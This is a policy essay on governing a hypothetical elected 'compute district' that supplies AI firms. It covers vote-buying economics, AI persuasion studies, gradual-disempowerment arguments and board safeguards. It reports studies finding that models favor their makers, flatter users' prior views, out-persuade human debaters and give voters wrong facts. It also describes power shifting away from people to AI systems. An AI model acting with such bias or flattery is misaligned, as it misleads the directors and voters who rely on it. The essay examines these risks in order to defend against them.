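The gain per deciding vote measures how tempted a firm would be to sway the election. It is not the price of a vote, since buying votes is illegal. It also overstates how many people the firm has to reach, because a candidate who is behind needs only enough extra votes to catch up. At 4 percent turnout, a firm could perhaps find 1,601 new voters among its employees, its suppliers and their families. Finding 24,001 would be much harder.

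High turnout offers less protection if the firm changes people's minds instead of bringing new supporters to the polls. To reverse a 52–48 loss, it has to win over just over 2 percent of voters. If it knows who will vote, it needs to persuade only 801 people at 4 percent turnout and 12,001 at 60 percent. Otherwise, it must persuade about 20,000 of the million eligible people, whatever the turnout.

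*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that chatbots could persuade voters for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting a voter's attention in both cases. At those prices, persuading 20,000 people would cost about $1 million to $2 million. The experiments measured opinions on policies such as the minimum wage, so changing votes for a candidate might cost far more. But even at ten times the price, the campaign would cost a small fraction of $400 million.

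The example leaves out the firm's opponents, who can also campaign. At Salt River Project, one outside group's heavy involvement seems to have helped turn out voters who disliked the group. Most boards also have several members, so one seat seldom decides a contract, and a court or legislature might overturn the board's decision. A firm would take all of this into account, but a campaign that raised its chance of getting the contract by only 10 percentage points would still be worth up to $40 million, about what the owners of Maine's utilities spent to defeat Pine Tree Power.

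The firm could also ignore the election and try to influence the elected board by lobbying directors, offering jobs to staff or supplying the only technical study. Higher voter turnout would not make any of these more expensive.

Local opposition also depends on who bears the losses. If the $400 million came from residents, it would average $400 per eligible voter, and many would notice. But hardly anyone in the district would have a reason to organize against the contract if it mainly created risks for people elsewhere.

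### Asking AI about AI

Staff at a compute district would probably use AI to forecast demand, compare chips and write the board's papers, and directors would probably use it to check those papers. No utility board has had to rely on advice from a product whose maker it was supposed to oversee.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models protect their makers' reputations. They used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable about their own makers' controversies than about other companies'. They found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

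The bias was fairly small. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favoritism toward the maker) to 1 (complete favoritism). A director reading one answer would have little chance of noticing a bias that took a large statistical test to detect. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended it.

Other evidence suggests that the bias depends on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated the chance that today's main approach to AI would lead to artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Two of OpenAI's models gave the same estimate whether or not the post they were judging named OpenAI, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9 percent lower when the post named Google. Neither test covers advice on buying chips or approving a contract, the advice a board would most need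 to check.

Models can also tell people what they want to hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants received advice on tasks such as dividing money and forecasting stock prices. In all 30 tasks, the advice disproportionately favored what the person was already inclined to do. If two directors leaned opposite ways on whether a safety rule was necessary, a model might therefore help each of them build a case for their own view.

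People may also rely on the advice too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the software and how accountable the user is. Directors who have to defend their votes in public might check the advice more carefully, but this is a guess until someone tests it on board members.

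If a manager used one company's model to write a forecast and a director used the same model to check it, their agreement would be weak evidence that the forecast was sound, as was the agreement of the Washington Public Power Supply System's advisers.

Despite these problems, AI could make part-time directors much less dependent on their staff. A director with a few hours to read a 400-page packet could ask a model to find missing costs, rerun a forecast with slower growth, or draft three smaller plans. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the board would understand its fallback better and have more proposals to choose from.

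To reduce the risk of bias, a board could put the same question to models from several companies, including at least one with no stake in the decision. It could also repeat the question with the companies' names swapped. If the recommendation changed, its directors would know to ask a person.

### AI persuasion in small elections

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

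The AI's advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is a concern for utility elections, since few voters know much about the candidates or the work. The advantage disappeared when the AI was limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It seems to have come mostly from supplying more information, so it may not carry over to a public meeting where everyone gets three minutes to speak.

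*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that roughly a third of the persuasive effect in an earlier set of experiments remained after a month. The effects were largest on a Massachusetts ballot measure, where they exceeded 10 points out of 100. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its influence in a real campaign is uncertain (Nature Asia, 2025).

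Unlike participants in experiments, real voters can also ignore a campaign's chatbot. Chen and colleagues thought getting voters' attention was the main obstacle, and that ordinary campaigning was still much easier to expand. The models they used, from 2024 and early 2025, were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. By the 2026 midterms, campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

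Millions of Americans now ask AI chatbots about elections, and McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have gotten voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. In a race that no newspaper covers, a chatbot's answer might be the only thing a voter reads about the candidates. If the race is for a compute district's board, the company that made the chatbot might also be seeking a contract with the district.

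AI can affect a board between elections too. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7 to 5 to reject a rule phasing out gas appliances, Canary Media reports. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments that, according to GovTech, came through an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. The vote was close enough that the comments could have mattered, but some members may have opposed the rule anyway. A utility board that usually hears from six people at a meeting would find it even harder to judge what 20,000 messages meant.

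The same technology could help people who have not taken part in local government. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that many residents lack the time to follow local proceedings that affect them, and suggests that AI could do some of the work. A tenant could get a summary of a rate proposal and send the board a comment in ten minutes. To benefit, boards would need a way to check that a comment came from a real resident who had approved it.

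### Whether a vote keeps its force

Officials have reasons besides elections to care what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought. If AI did that work, institutions would lose less by neglecting people. People would also have less bargaining power, since strikes or lower tax payments would do little damage. Over time, their votes and purchases could lose influence too, even if no one set out to seize power.

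This might happen on a small scale in a compute district. A power district that gets 90 percent of its income from residents and local businesses has to keep them reasonably satisfied. A compute district might get 90 percent of its income from three AI companies and need only a few dozen employees. It would then have less financial reason to satisfy residents, even though they would still elect its board.

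*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries that live on oil income and need their citizens' labor less. The comparison is useful, though its claim that most citizens of such countries, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its elections and courts were strong before the oil money arrived. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

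*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to automated processes. The members of the Pedernales and Black Warrior electric cooperatives were in a similar position for decades.

Both cooperatives later improved, partly because of lawsuits, and reform at Pedernales also took the work of reporters and criminal investigators. If AI made courts, newspapers and prosecutors less dependent on the public at the same time, voters in a captured compute district might have no outside institution to help them.

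*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt the argument. Even if people earned no wages, they would still own the companies and machines that AI made profitable, and governments could tax AI's income heavily and share it out. If developers had made AI reliably follow human intentions, people who held formal power would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. The essay therefore argues that a small group gaining extreme power, or AI pursuing harmful goals, is much more likely than everyone gradually losing control of well-behaved AI. It also predicts that society will have time to respond as the problems appear.

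*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that a lack of time has always limited self-government, and that machines that do people's work would free up that time. A resident who no longer had a job could attend board meetings, read the budget and run for a seat. But many retired people already have the time, and most utility seats in the San Joaquin Valley are still uncontested.

Democracies spend heavily on pensions partly because retired people vote, which offers some reassurance that votes can protect people who no longer work. But workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own later, so pensions don't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

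Ordinary voters lose influence whether power shifts to AI systems or to a few people who own them, so the distinction matters little for an elected board. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become concentrated once governments no longer need most people's labor. A vote would keep more of its force if courts enforced the result and the board could cut off something powerful people needed, such as electricity or chips. The vote would mean much less if the board depended on the companies it oversaw for its budget, information and security.

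### What the evidence supports in a board's design

#### Elections and seats

Holding board elections on the same day as national elections has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from cities and schools. In the hypothetical compute district, high turnout made influence more expensive but still profitable.

One person, one vote affects who wins, as SRP's 2026 election showed when nearly the same voters preferred different slates under two counting rules. The evidence that equal votes improve service is weaker, because the comparison of California's water systems didn't separate the effect of voting rights from that of size. A compute district would face pressure to give more votes to customers who bought more computing time, much as SRP gives more votes to people with more land.

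Equal votes might not produce equal influence. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that equal voting rests on the assumption that citizens bring roughly similar mental abilities to a decision, which becomes less true if some have much better AI than others. Lovén also warns that a public computing cooperative would shift power to whoever wrote the rules for dividing computing time. A compute district's voters should know whether the board or the staff writes those rules.

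Adding appointed seats to an elected board could bring in expertise or represent people outside the district. Central Basin's board now has seats for its wholesale customers, but no study has established whether they improve its performance. Maine's voters rejected Pine Tree Power's mixed board, so it was never tried. For a compute district, a seat filled by a state or national government would address harm outside the district, while a seat for large customers would give AI companies formal power over their supplier.

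#### Staff, inspectors and disclosure

The Supply System's failure is a good argument for giving a board technical staff who don't report to the general manager. Two or three engineers could check forecasts, prepare smaller plans and tell directors what would happen if they rejected the manager's proposal. The evidence for this is indirect. Oregon's school budgets support the view that a better fallback limits an agenda setter's power, but no study has compared utility boards that have their own analysts with boards that don't. The analysts could also come to share the managers' views, particularly if they hoped to work for them later.

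An outside inspector has more support from actual cases. California's State Auditor exposed Central Basin's mismanagement, but only about five years after the board set up its secret fund. A similar delay could be disastrous with frontier AI, so an inspector would need the power to stop work before it starts. The Nebraska Power Review Board's power over new plants is a closer precedent for this.

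Konisky and Teodoro's figures on air-pollution fines suggest that inspectors may be lenient with public bodies. To make leniency easier to detect, a compute district's inspector should publish how often it objected and what changed as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider an untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact", so they would also require the inspector to test that power.

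Ball prefers several competing private inspectors to one central regulator. The government would license the inspectors, and developers that chose to join the system would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better tests, but developers might also look for the most lenient inspector, which Ball's plan tries to limit. Public utilities provide little evidence on a voluntary system like this.

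Disclosure rules have helped when people used the information. Newspaper reports about directors' pay led to the removal of Tri-County's whole board within months, and Kwoka found lower prices where utilities' governing bodies met in public. For a data center, useful disclosures would include large requests for power or chips, directors' income from AI companies, and campaign spending by outside groups. There is no comparable evidence on what a frontier developer can safely publish about its models' dangerous abilities.

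#### A panel chosen by lot

None of the utilities described here has let a panel chosen by lot make a binding decision, so their record can't show whether sortition would work better than elections. The closest equivalent is a citizens' advisory committee, but few elected boards have one, and its members might not be chosen at random.

A panel's small size could make it easier to protect from AI persuasion or easier to manipulate. If organizers controlled what the members read, a biased briefing could influence all of them at once.

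A utility with an elected board could test citizen panels with AI advisers at fairly low cost. Before the board voted on a long-term supply plan, several panels of randomly chosen customers could review it, some with an AI adviser and some with only human experts. The utility would publish each panel's recommendation and reasons alongside the board's. Researchers could then see whether the panels' recommendations differed from the board's, and how much the AI adviser had changed the panel members' minds.
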